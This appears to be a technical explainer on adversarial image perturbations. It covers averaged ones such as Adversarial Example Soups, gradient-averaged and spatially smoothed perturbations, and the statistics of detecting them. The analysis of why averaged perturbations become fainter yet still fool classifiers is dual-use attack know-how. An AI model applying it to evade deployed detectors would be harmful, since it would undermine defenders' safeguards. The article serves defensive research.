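# Detecting adversarial inputs built from averaged or smoothed perturbations

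## Adversarial images, perturbation budgets and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change is a faint pattern of adjustments to pixel values, computed for one particular picture. Researchers call this pattern a perturbation and write it δ. An attacker who has computed several perturbations for the same picture can average them pixel by pixel. Averaging tends to cancel the differences between them and keep what they share, so the result is fainter than the original perturbations, but it often still causes the model to misclassify the picture.

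If averaging makes an adversarial image look cleaner, the model's defender needs to know whether it also makes the image harder to detect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Adversarial Example Soups* and reported that it improves "stealthiness", by which they meant image quality. They ran no detector. Visibility is how noticeable a change is to a person, while statistical stealthiness is how hard it is for any test to tell adversarial inputs from clean ones by their distribution. A perturbation could be hard to see but easy to detect, because a program can pick up regularities that no viewer would notice.

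### Classifiers, losses and the size of a change

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Each pixel in a colour picture has three values (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

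For a classifier f and a clean image x with correct label y, x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) differs from y and the perturbation δ stays within a size limit. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) adds the sensible condition that f must classify x correctly.

Two measures of a perturbation's size are commonly used to set the limit. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

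In a picture of four grey pixels, with one value each, the perturbation (16, −16, 16, −16) has an L-infinity norm of 16, because the largest change to any value is 16. Its L2 norm is the square root of 4 × 256, which is 32. The perturbation (16, 0, 0, 0) has the same L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm is only 16. The norms differ in this way because L-infinity depends only on the largest change, while L2 reflects the changes to all the values. Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, a measure of the typical change per value, which is 16 for the first perturbation and 8 for the second.

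Most attack studies on images limit perturbations using the L-infinity norm, which Doldo and colleagues call the predominant norm in computer vision. This limit is the budget, ε. Yang and colleagues use a budget of 16, about 6% of the full brightness scale. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also capped ε at 16 in their later experiments, reasoning that people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all.

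### How the iterative sign method spends its budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes this small can overturn a classifier's answer, starting with a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.001 and a change of one brightness level, the sum grows by about 150. Random changes of the same size push some terms up and others down, and their expected effect is zero.

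Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complex, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how steeply the loss would rise if each pixel value were increased. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the corresponding pixel value by the full ε in that direction, in one step.

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterative method by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

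$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here x₀ is the clean image, L is the loss and α is the step size. Clip moves any value more than ε from the clean image back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. Each iteration moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then applies Clip. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which many robustness tests use, follows the same rule and often starts from a random point within the budget.

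The method tends to drive pixel values to the edge of the budget because a sign step, unlike an ordinary gradient step, stays the same length as the gradient shrinks. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves in one direction until clipping stops it. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier (budget 4, steps of 1), but the standard software packages they examined do not check for success, so the packages run every step even after the classifier has been fooled.

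A theoretical argument supports the same tendency. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that if the loss is treated as linear near the image, the best perturbation within an L-infinity budget sets every value to either +ε or −ε. They then ran PGD until it converged on CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8, and found most of the resulting values at those two extremes. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) likewise assumes, as a safe simplification, that strong attacks nearly always use their whole budget.

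Short runs push fewer values to the edge of the budget. Yang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6, which add up to exactly 16, so a value reaches the edge only if all ten steps go in the same direction. One step the other way leaves it at 12.8, and two leave it at 9.6. Their image-quality scores are consistent with this. For single perturbations from ten different attacks, the scores imply a root-mean-square change of between 11 and 12 levels, compared with 16 if every value were at the edge. Kurakin and colleagues use 20 steps of 1 for a budget of 16, so that a value can take two steps in the wrong direction and still finish at the edge.

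An ordinary perturbation from this family has many values at or near the limit set by its budget. An average of several perturbations can reach that limit only where all of them reach it with the same sign.

### Surrogates, targets and transfer

Computing the gradient in the formula above requires access to the model. An attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target model. If it does, the perturbation is said to transfer.

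Adversarial images built on one model often fail to fool another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built adversarial examples from 1,000 images on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16. The iterative sign method, run for ten steps, fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 much less often (49.2%) but VGG-16 more often (54.6%), probably because repeated steps fit the perturbation to quirks of ResNet-50 that other models do not share.

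Yang and colleagues proposed averaging mainly to improve transfer between models, and the cleaner look was a by-product. In the realistic setting, therefore, the detector guards a model the attacker has never had access to, and many of the adversarial inputs fail to fool that model.

### What a detector does

A detector flags inputs as adversarial but, unlike a robust classifier, does not have to label them correctly. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes the detector as a third party that rejects adversarial inputs and passes clean ones to the classifier. A detector typically computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold.

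Detectors that judge one input at a time examine either the image itself or the response of the classifier they protect. *FeatureLens* (2025), for example, computes 51 numbers from the image that describe properties such as frequency content, edges and texture, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether the image is adversarial. Most of the detectors that *Learning to Verify* (2026) reviews examine the protected classifier's response, in its internal features, gradients or output probabilities.

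A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because clean inputs vastly outnumber adversarial ones in most real settings. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch 95 of the 100 adversarial images in a million but also raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real.

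Authors also define the true positive rate differently. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) computes it over all adversarial inputs, while Aldahdooh and colleagues compute it over only those that fooled the classifier. The two rates can differ widely for transferred perturbations. For example, if 365 of 1,000 adversarial images fool the target, and a detector flags 300 of those and 100 of the rest, its true positive rate is 82% over the images that fooled the target and 40% over all of them.

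A detector's true positive rate also depends on the attack. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, one of the older detectors used for comparison caught 95.3% of PGD examples but only 59.9% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that generalizes better. It was trained only on PGD examples but still separated clean images well from four other kinds of adversarial image. A good result on ordinary perturbations is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch averaged ones.

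Because both rates depend on the threshold, many papers report the AUC instead. It is the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The adversarial image scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector catches two of the three adversarial images and raises no false alarms. At 0.35 it catches all three but wrongly flags one of the four clean images. The AUC is the same at every threshold, even at 0.95, where the detector catches nothing.

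*REALIS* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated pictures, a neighbouring problem. One detector had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images at its default threshold, because nearly all its scores, for real and generated pictures alike, fell below that threshold. An AUC of 0.81 means that a usable threshold may exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone has found one or how many false alarms it would produce.

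### One input or a batch

A detector can also judge a whole batch of inputs at once, using a two-sample test to check whether the batch could have come from the same source as a set of known clean images. The counterpart of the false positive rate is the significance level, the chance of an alarm on a clean batch, which the tester fixes in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is the chance of an alarm when the batch does differ, and corresponds to the true positive rate. It depends on the size of the difference and the number of inputs.

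Whether a detector tests single images or batches matters a lot for faint perturbations. Suppose a statistic of clean images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an adversarial perturbation shifts the mean to 0.3. The statistic is nearly useless for single images, with an AUC of about 0.58. But its average over 100 independent images has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the shift with a power of about 91%. If averaging perturbations weakens a statistical trace without removing it, a batch test could still succeed where single-image detectors fail.

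A batch test, however, has to wait for enough inputs, whereas a single-input detector such as the one in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), fitted beforehand on clean images only, can classify each image as it arrives, without a reference set. The batch test also needs a good share of its inputs to be adversarial. If only ten of the 100 images in the example carry the perturbation, the shift in the average drops to 0.03 and the power to about 9%, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. An alarm on a batch also does not identify which of the images are adversarial.

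## Three things that can be averaged: finished perturbations, gradients and neighbouring pixels

Papers on adversarial attacks use "averaged" and "smoothed" for three operations, and the differences between their results matter for detection. An attacker can average several finished perturbations made for the same picture, which makes the change to the picture fainter wherever the perturbations disagree. An attacker can also average gradients while computing a single perturbation, which usually leaves the change about as strong as before. The third option is to average each pixel of a perturbation with its neighbours, which removes fine detail but often goes with a larger change.

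### Averaging finished perturbations

Researchers who develop a new transfer attack run it many times to find good settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Yang and colleagues found this tuning in all 30 papers on transfer attacks that they examined. Their method, Adversarial Example Soups (AES), averages the discarded images pixel by pixel with the best one.

Suppose m sessions (complete runs of an attack) on a clean image x produce the perturbations δ₁ to δₘ. Averaging the images amounts to averaging the perturbations:

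$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x+\delta_i) = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i$$

Averaging the adversarial images leaves the clean image unchanged because each of them contains the same clean image. No later step enlarges the averaged perturbation, and it stays within the budget without clipping because the mean of numbers between −ε and ε also lies in that range.

AES comes in two forms. In AES-tune, the sessions use slightly different hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before running the attack. For an attack that randomly resizes the picture before computing each gradient, the ten resize rates run from 1.132 to 1.150. In AES-rand, every session uses the same hyperparameters, and the sessions differ only by chance. The resizing attack, for example, applies its random transformation with a probability of 0.5 at each step. Graphics processors also don't always repeat a calculation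 exactly, so even an attack with no random steps can give slightly different perturbations.

The effect of averaging depends on how similar the perturbations from different sessions are. The session correlation, ρ, measures this similarity from 0 for unrelated perturbations to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 1, the average is the same as the original perturbation.

Yang and colleagues tested ten existing attacks using four surrogate networks, with a perturbation budget of 16. For each attack, they ran ten sessions on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly. When they varied the number of sessions from 1 to 20 for one attack, transfer improved up to about ten sessions and then levelled off. The averaging itself takes 0.036 seconds per image. The paper's title describes the gains as "for free", which is fair for a researcher who has already done the tuning,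 but an attacker starting from nothing has to run all ten sessions.

The main experiments use a uniform average, which weights the ten sessions equally. For one attack, Yang and colleagues also tried a weighted average, ranking the sessions by how well they transferred to a separate test model. The best session got a weight of 25/205 (about 12%) and the worst 16/205 (about 8%). The weighted average transferred no better than the uniform one, which is unsurprising with weights so nearly equal. A third, "greedy" version combines the five best sessions with five others and did slightly better. Both alternatives need a test model for the ranking, so uniform averaging is the simplest version for a defender to expect.

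### The analogy with model soups

AES borrows its name and its reasoning from work on network weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned one pre-trained network many times with different hyperparameters, then averaged the weights of the resulting networks to make a single network. From 72 fine-tuned versions of an image classifier, the best had an accuracy of 80.38% on ImageNet, while the uniform average of all 72 reached only 79.97%. A greedy soup did better, at 81.03%. It adds networks one at a time, in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out pictures does not fall. (The greedy version of AES is cruder, since it picks sessions by rank and never tests whether adding one helps.)

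The uniform soup looks better on test images that differ from the training data. It averaged 51.45% accuracy over five sets of such images, compared with 47.83% for the network that did best on ImageNet. Testing on these images is the closer parallel to transfer, where a perturbation is applied to a model that was not used to make it.

Wortsman and colleagues attribute the success of soups to the shape of the loss landscape, in which each point is a set of weights and its height is the loss. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights often lie in the same basin, so their average has a low loss too. If they lay in separate basins, the average could land on the ridge between them.

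Yang and colleagues apply this to images. Pixel values replace weights, the surrogate replaces the training data, and the unknown target replaces new data. The attacker wants a high loss, so the basin becomes a hill. As evidence that the sessions reach the same hill, they show that the sessions perform almost equally well. Against one defended model, ten sessions of the momentum attack (which adds past gradients to the current one) had success rates between 26.3% and 28.1% and average losses between 1.08 and 1.12.

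This is weak evidence, because two separate hills can have the same height. A direct test would measure the loss at points between two sessions. Yang and colleagues compared outputs instead because, they say, images have too many dimensions to draw the landscape easily. But Wortsman and colleagues drew a two-dimensional slice of a loss landscape for a network with far more weights than an image has pixels. Better evidence for the assumption is that the averages mostly transfer better than single perturbations.

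*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a defence that combines the weights of networks trained to withstand different kinds of perturbation. It does not average adversarial images, though its name could suggest otherwise.

### Averaging along a single run

An older form of weight averaging uses successive states of one training run. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) presented stochastic weight averaging, a version for neural networks.

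In December 2024 the idea reached adversarial images. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. They start with 160 steps of an ordinary attack, then fine-tune the image by pushing the surrogate's internal features towards the target label and away from the correct one. After five warm-up steps, they average the snapshots from ten fine-tuning steps, giving later snapshots more weight:

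$$x_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^{\,9-i}\,x_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^{\,9-i}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

The paper's formula leaves out the denominator, but its remark that γ = 1 gives a simple average implies one. With γ = 0.8, the last snapshot has 22% of the weight and the first only 3%. Setting γ to 0 would keep only the last snapshot, as earlier fine-tuning methods did.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the last snapshot is a poor choice because fine-tuning tends to move around the edge of a flat, favourable region without settling in the middle. An average of points around the edge lies closer to the centre. They support this with plots of the score other models give the target label, where the averaged image is nearer the middle of the high-scoring area.

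The gain in transfer can be large. For one attack, from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the success rate rose from 34.8% with the earlier fine-tuning method to 50.3% with the new one. The new method also measures the importance of features differently, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

For a defender, this kind of average should be much closer to an ordinary perturbation than an AES average is, because its snapshots come from one session and share the 160 steps before fine-tuning. If each fine-tuning step moves a pixel value by at most 2 levels, the step size in these experiments, no value in the average can be more than about 5.6 levels from the last snapshot. Perturbations from two separate sessions with a budget of 16 can differ by 32 levels at the same position.

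### Averaging gradients while making the perturbation

Attackers were averaging gradients well before AES. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that a network's loss is bumpy at small scales. The bumps differ between models, so a gradient that follows them transfers poorly. Their variance-reduced attack makes m copies of the current image, adds different random noise ξᵢ to each, and averages the gradients before taking the usual sign step:

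$$G_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x_t+\xi_i,y)$$

In their main ImageNet test, Wu and colleagues used 20 copies, noise with a standard deviation of 15 and a budget of 15. They allowed the ordinary and variance-reduced attacks 100 gradient computations each per image. Transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 was 50.1% with the ordinary attack and 80.6% with the variance-reduced attack.

When an attack averages gradients, the sign step keeps only the direction of the average and discards its size. If three noisy copies give gradients of 0.9, −0.4 and −0.2 for one pixel value, the mean is 0.1, so the attack raises the value by a full step. It would take the same step if the mean were 100. By contrast, if three finished perturbations hold 16, −16 and −16 at that position, their average is −5.3, so the disagreement between them makes the change fainter.

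Gradient averaging could push more values to the edge of the budget if it makes the sign steadier from one step to the next. Wu and colleagues took five steps of 5 with a budget of 15, so three steps in the same direction were enough to reach the edge.

Yang and colleagues' single perturbations fit this reasoning. Their root-mean-square change is 11.3 and 11.9 levels for two attacks that average gradients around the image, and 11.5 levels for the momentum attack, which does not sample gradients there.

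The 2018 method is now mainly of historical interest, but its idea is still common. In their review of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues list using gradients from several nearby points among the techniques that help. One attack of this type succeeded 67.9% of the time on average across 13 models and defences, compared with 27.7% for the plain iterative sign method. The strongest gradient-based attack in that comparison, at 77.5%, also samples points around the image. A few attacks in the review replace the sign with a graded function, so a weak average gradient can make their steps smaller.

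Attacks that combine the outputs of several surrogate models belong in this group too. They average the models' probabilities, raw scores or losses before the sign step and produce one perturbation. An attacker can also run such an attack ten times and average the finished perturbations, as Yang and colleagues did with several gradient-averaging attacks.

### Smoothing across neighbouring pixels

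Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness rises and falls across a picture. A slow fade from dark to light has a low spatial frequency, while a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest possible. A spatially smoothed perturbation is a single perturbation in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, so it has little fine detail.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, define low frequency through the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves. In a picture d pixels wide, wave number j completes j half-cycles across it, so its period is 2d/j pixels. Guo and colleagues keep only the waves whose numbers fall below a chosen fraction of d, horizontally and vertically. With d = 224 and a fraction of 1/8, the shortest remaining waves are about 16 pixels long, and the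 attacker adjusts 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528.

A second definition measures roughness directly. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, blur the perturbation and measure what the blur removes:

$$\Omega(\delta)=\lVert \delta - h*\delta\rVert_2^2$$

Here h∗δ is the perturbation after blurring with a filter h. Dividing Ω by the squared L2 norm of δ gives a relative roughness that does not depend on the perturbation's overall strength.

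Under these definitions, a perturbation can be both large and smooth, because size depends on its values and smoothness depends on the differences between neighbouring values. The perturbations (16, 16, 16, 16) and (16, −16, 16, −16) are equally large by either norm, but the first has no roughness, while the second switches between its extremes at every pixel.

Smooth perturbations often have to be larger. The direction in which a classifier is most sensitive usually contains a lot of fine detail. Blurring that detail away makes the perturbation point less directly at the classifier's decision boundary, so it must be larger to cross it. On ResNet-101, Dabouei and colleagues found that their smooth perturbations had an average L2 norm about twice that of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The smooth perturbations had a relative roughness of 0.036, compared with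 0.827 for DeepFool. Guo and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they restricted another minimum-size attack to low frequencies. At a fraction of 1/8, it still fooled the classifier every time, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large.

The extreme case is a perturbation with no spatial detail. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, Dabouei and colleagues increased the blur until it was about as wide as the image. The attack then did little more than add a constant to each colour channel, but it still fooled the classifier on half the images.

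Clipping each pixel separately to keep it between black and white can create sharp steps in a smooth perturbation at edges in the picture. Dabouei and colleagues therefore spread each correction over the surrounding pixels. A defender may still find sharp steps in smooth perturbations from attacks that clip pixel by pixel.

### The same four pixels, averaged two ways

For example, two sessions might perturb the same picture, which has four grey pixels in a row. Session A ends with the perturbation (16, 16, −16, 16) and session B with (16, −16, −16, −16). Averaging across sessions gives (16, 0, −16, 0). The first and third pixels keep their full change because both sessions changed them by the same amount, while the opposite changes to the second and fourth cancel.

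Smoothing can be applied to A alone by replacing each pixel with the mean of itself and the pixels on either side. At each end, where a neighbour is missing, the end pixel counts twice. The result is (16, 5.3, 5.3, 5.3). The third pixel has changed sign, from −16 to 5.3, only because of the pixels next to it.

| Perturbation | Values | Largest change | L2 norm | Relative roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
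| Session A | (16, 16, −16, 16) | 16 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Session B | (16, −16, −16, −16) | 16 | 32 | 0.22 |
| Average of A and B | (16, 0, −16, 0) | 16 | 22.6 | 0.33 |
| A smoothed across neighbours | (16, 5.3, 5.3, 5.3) | 16 | 18.5 | 0.07 |

The roughness column uses Dabouei and colleagues' measure, with the same three-pixel mean as the blur. The average of A and B is fainter than B but rougher relative to its size. Averaging across sessions combines values at the same position and ignores neighbouring pixels, so it need not smooth anything. A real average could still be smoother than the perturbations that went into it if they share mainly coarse patterns and differ in fine detail. Yang and colleagues did not measure the spatial frequencies of their averages, so their results don't show whether this happened.

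The smoothed version of A is also fainter, but only because the example doesn't strengthen it after smoothing. Smoothing changes the sign of the third pixel, which opposes the direction that the attack computed for it. An attacker would usually need to strengthen the smoothed version for it to succeed, which is how a smooth perturbation ends up large.

### Cases on the border

An attacker might scale an average back up to the full budget. With a budget of 16, doubling an average of (8, 0, −8, 4) gives (16, 0, −16, 8). This still counts as an averaged perturbation because the proportions between the pixels come from averaging, and a detector that responds to those proportions should treat the two versions alike. But findings about faint perturbations no longer apply to the scaled version. Dabouei and colleagues similarly scaled smooth perturbations to a largest change of 16 for their transfer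 tests.

However, scaling by the largest change would often achieve little, because an average over a whole picture can easily contain a few values already at the limit. Suppose ten sessions were unrelated and every value in each was +16 or −16. All ten would agree by chance at about 294 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture. The L-infinity norm of the average would then be 16, the same as for a single session, even though most of the perturbation would be much fainter. A final sign step would change the average more, moving every nonzero value to +16 or −16. This would erase the differences in size between them, so the result would resemble an ordinary full-strength perturbation.

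Averages of two different attacks are easier to classify. A session is a complete run of any attack, so such an average fits the definition as long as both runs used the same clean picture. Yang and colleagues tested two pairs of attacks, choosing attacks within each pair that transferred about equally well. Both averages transferred better and looked cleaner than the examples they were made from. They suggest that someone could do this with adversarial images found online. The images would have to line up exactly, though. If one had been cropped or resized, the average might show ghosting.

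A method in the review by Wang and colleagues falls between gradient averaging and spatial smoothing. It blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels before the sign step, as a shortcut for attacking many slightly shifted copies of the picture. Neighbouring pixels then tend to change in the same direction, and Dabouei and colleagues note that the finished perturbations consist mainly of low frequencies. These perturbations therefore count as spatially smoothed, but the sign step keeps them strong.

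*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines ten attacks in several stages. In each stage, every attack produces an adversarial image, and a weighted average of these images becomes the starting image for the next stage. The method learns the weights by rewarding both a successful attack and visual similarity to the clean image. Each stage can also include its unaltered input in the average. In the first stage that input is the clean image, so giving it a weight of 30% would shrink the whole perturbation by 30%, including the parts on which all the attacks agree. The faintness of the final perturbation may come from this dilution or from the reward for visual similarity, so good image-quality scores for DASH are weak evidence about what plain averaging does.

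## How much averaging shrinks a perturbation, and why the attack survives

Averaging makes a perturbation fainter only where the sessions disagree. A formula gives the size of the averaged perturbation from the amount of disagreement. We can also apply the formula in reverse to published image-quality scores to estimate how much real sessions agreed.

### A shared part and a session-specific part

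Suppose each session's perturbation is the sum of two parts:

$$\delta_i = s + u_i$$

The shared part s comes from what the sessions have in common, such as the picture and the surrogate. The session-specific part uᵢ comes from chance or small differences in settings. It averages to zero over many sessions and is unrelated to s and to the same part in other sessions.

Let S be the mean square of s (the average of its squared pixel values) and U the mean square of a typical uᵢ. The product of two unrelated parts averages to zero, so the parts' mean squares add, and a single perturbation has a mean square of S + U. The session correlation ρ is the shared fraction of that total, S/(S + U).

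The average of m sessions is s plus the average of the uᵢ. The sum of m unrelated parts has a mean square of mU. Dividing the sum by m divides its mean square by m², which leaves U/m. So the mean square of the average, as a fraction r of the single-session value, is

$$r=\frac{S+U/m}{S+U}=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

The four-pixel sessions from earlier, (16, 16, −16, 16) and (16, −16, −16, −16), provide a check. Their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero, so ρ is 0 and r is 1/2. The L2 norm did fall from 32 to 22.6, a factor of √½.

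The two-part model only helps interpret ρ, and the formula holds even though real sessions won't fit that model exactly. We define ρ as the product of two different sessions' values at the same pixel, averaged over all pixels and all pairs of sessions, then divided by the mean square of a single session. With this definition, the formula is an identity that follows from multiplying out the square of the average.

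Averaging more sessions cannot bring r below ρ. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten sessions gives an r of 0.55, twenty gives 0.525, and a thousand still leaves just over half the original mean square. The first ten sessions remove 90% of the session-specific part, and the next ten remove only another 5%. The typical change per pixel value scales with √r, so at an r of 0.55 it is still 74% of its original size.

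Averaging can shrink a perturbation without reducing its L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change at any position. The average stays within the budget ε and still reaches the limit wherever every session reaches it with the same sign. If ten sessions each end at +16 or −16 at some other position and split eight to two, the average there is 9.6 levels from the clean value, and if they split evenly it is zero. A robustness test that records only ε would list the single perturbation and the average as equally large.

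### Estimating the correlation from published scores

Yang and colleagues did not report session correlations, but they did report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the mean-square error (MSE) between two images:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a fainter change. Halving the mean-square error adds about 3 dB. A perturbation with every value at +16 or −16 has a PSNR of 24.05 dB. Unlike some other image-quality measures, PSNR does not depend on where in the picture the changes fall.

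The mean-square error between an adversarial image and its clean original is the mean square of the perturbation. A rise in PSNR after averaging therefore gives r directly, and r gives ρ:

$$r=10^{-\Delta\text{PSNR}/10},\qquad \rho=\frac{mr-1}{m-1}$$

DIM, the attack that randomly resizes the picture, gives a PSNR of 26.92 dB for a single perturbation and 31.94 dB for an average of ten. The rise of 5.02 dB implies an r of about 0.31 and a ρ of about 0.24. The root-mean-square change falls from 11.5 to 6.4 brightness levels. For the momentum attack, MI, the PSNR rises only from 26.95 to 28.64 dB, so r is about 0.68 and ρ about 0.64. For VMI, a version of MI that also uses gradients from points around the image, it rises from 27.09 to 27.63 dB, and ρ is about 0.87.

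These correlations are estimated from published scores, and nobody has measured them directly on these perturbations. The main weakness is that the scores are averages over 1,000 pictures, and averaging decibels gives a different result from averaging mean squares. If r were 0.2 for half the pictures and 0.5 for the other half, the average rise would be 5.0 dB, which implies an r of 0.32, but the true mean of r would be 0.35. The estimates of ρ are therefore probably a little low.

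Clipping to the range from 0 to 255 has the opposite effect. A white pixel can only get darker, so any sessions that change it must change it in the same direction, whatever the attack computed. Rounding to whole brightness levels hardly matters, because it adds a mean-square error of about 0.08, compared with about 42 for the DIM average. A smaller mismatch is that the single-perturbation scores come from one setting of each attack, while the averages combine ten slightly different settings.

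Separate figures from Yang and colleagues support the order of the estimates. They repeated each attack with fixed settings and recorded how much the success rate varied between sessions. The standard deviation, averaged over four target models, was about 0.4 percentage points for VMI, 0.5 for MI and 0.8 for DIM, which has the lowest estimated correlation.

The sources of disagreement differ between attacks. MI has no random step, yet repeating it with identical settings gives an estimated ρ of only 0.78, probably because tiny differences in a graphics processor's arithmetic can flip the sign of a near-zero gradient. The pixel value then moves a full step the other way, and every later gradient is computed on a slightly different image. Varying the momentum setting as well lowers ρ to 0.64. For DIM, varying the settings barely changes ρ (0.24, compared with 0.22 for fixed settings), presumably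 because the random resizing already has a much larger effect than the settings do.

VMI's high correlation fits its design. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as correcting the gradient at each step using the mean gradient in the neighbourhood of the image. This averages out much of the randomness before it reaches the finished perturbation. Gradient averaging does not always have this effect. PGN, an attack that looks for flat regions of the loss, also samples 20 points per step, but its estimated ρ is only 0.41. It samples from a neighbourhood twice as wide, which may leave more variation between sessions.

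### Why a smaller perturbation can have the same effect

For small changes, the target model's loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss at the clean image, and g·δ multiplies each pixel change by the corresponding gradient entry and adds the results. Replacing δ with an average of m perturbations gives

$$L\Big(x+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i\Big)\approx L(x)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}g\cdot\delta_i$$

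Under this approximation, the average perturbation raises the loss by the mean of the separate perturbations' increases, but it is smaller than they are by a factor of √r. In the four-pixel example, suppose the target's gradient is (0.03, 0.02, −0.03, 0.01) per brightness level. Session A's perturbation raises the loss by 1.44 and session B's by 0.48. Their average is fainter than either and raises the loss by 0.96, the mean of the two.

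Averaging cancels the session-specific parts of the perturbations, but this does little to weaken the attack because those parts were computed without the target model. They raise the target's loss in some sessions and lower it in others, so on average they increase a perturbation's norm but not its effect. With DIM's estimated r of 0.31, the averaged perturbation would raise the loss about 1.8 times as much per unit of L2 norm as a single perturbation does.

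Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the direction of an averaged perturbation separately from its size. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they computed perturbations on 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of the picture per network, and averaged all 2,700. They then kept only the sign of each value in the average and set every value's magnitude to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five brightness levels. They did the same to perturbations from a single network, ResNet-50, so that both kinds were the same size.

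Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean pictures correctly. Their accuracy fell to 63.3% with the single-network perturbations from the iterative sign method, and to 13.2% with the averaged perturbations. The single-network perturbations had an advantage because they were made on ResNet-50, which was also one of the four test networks. Averaging produced a much better direction of attack, but much of the benefit may come from combining so many different networks, which repeated sessions on one surrogate cannot provide.

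Menn and colleagues also found that the shared part is recognisable. Their averages contain a faint, inverted copy of the object in the picture, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. Participants shown the enlarged averages without the pictures chose the right class from a list of 20 about 81% of the time. Restricting the perturbation to the object's outline and interior cut the test networks' accuracy to between 32% and 37%. Restricting it to the background left accuracy above 60%, although the background covers more of the picture.

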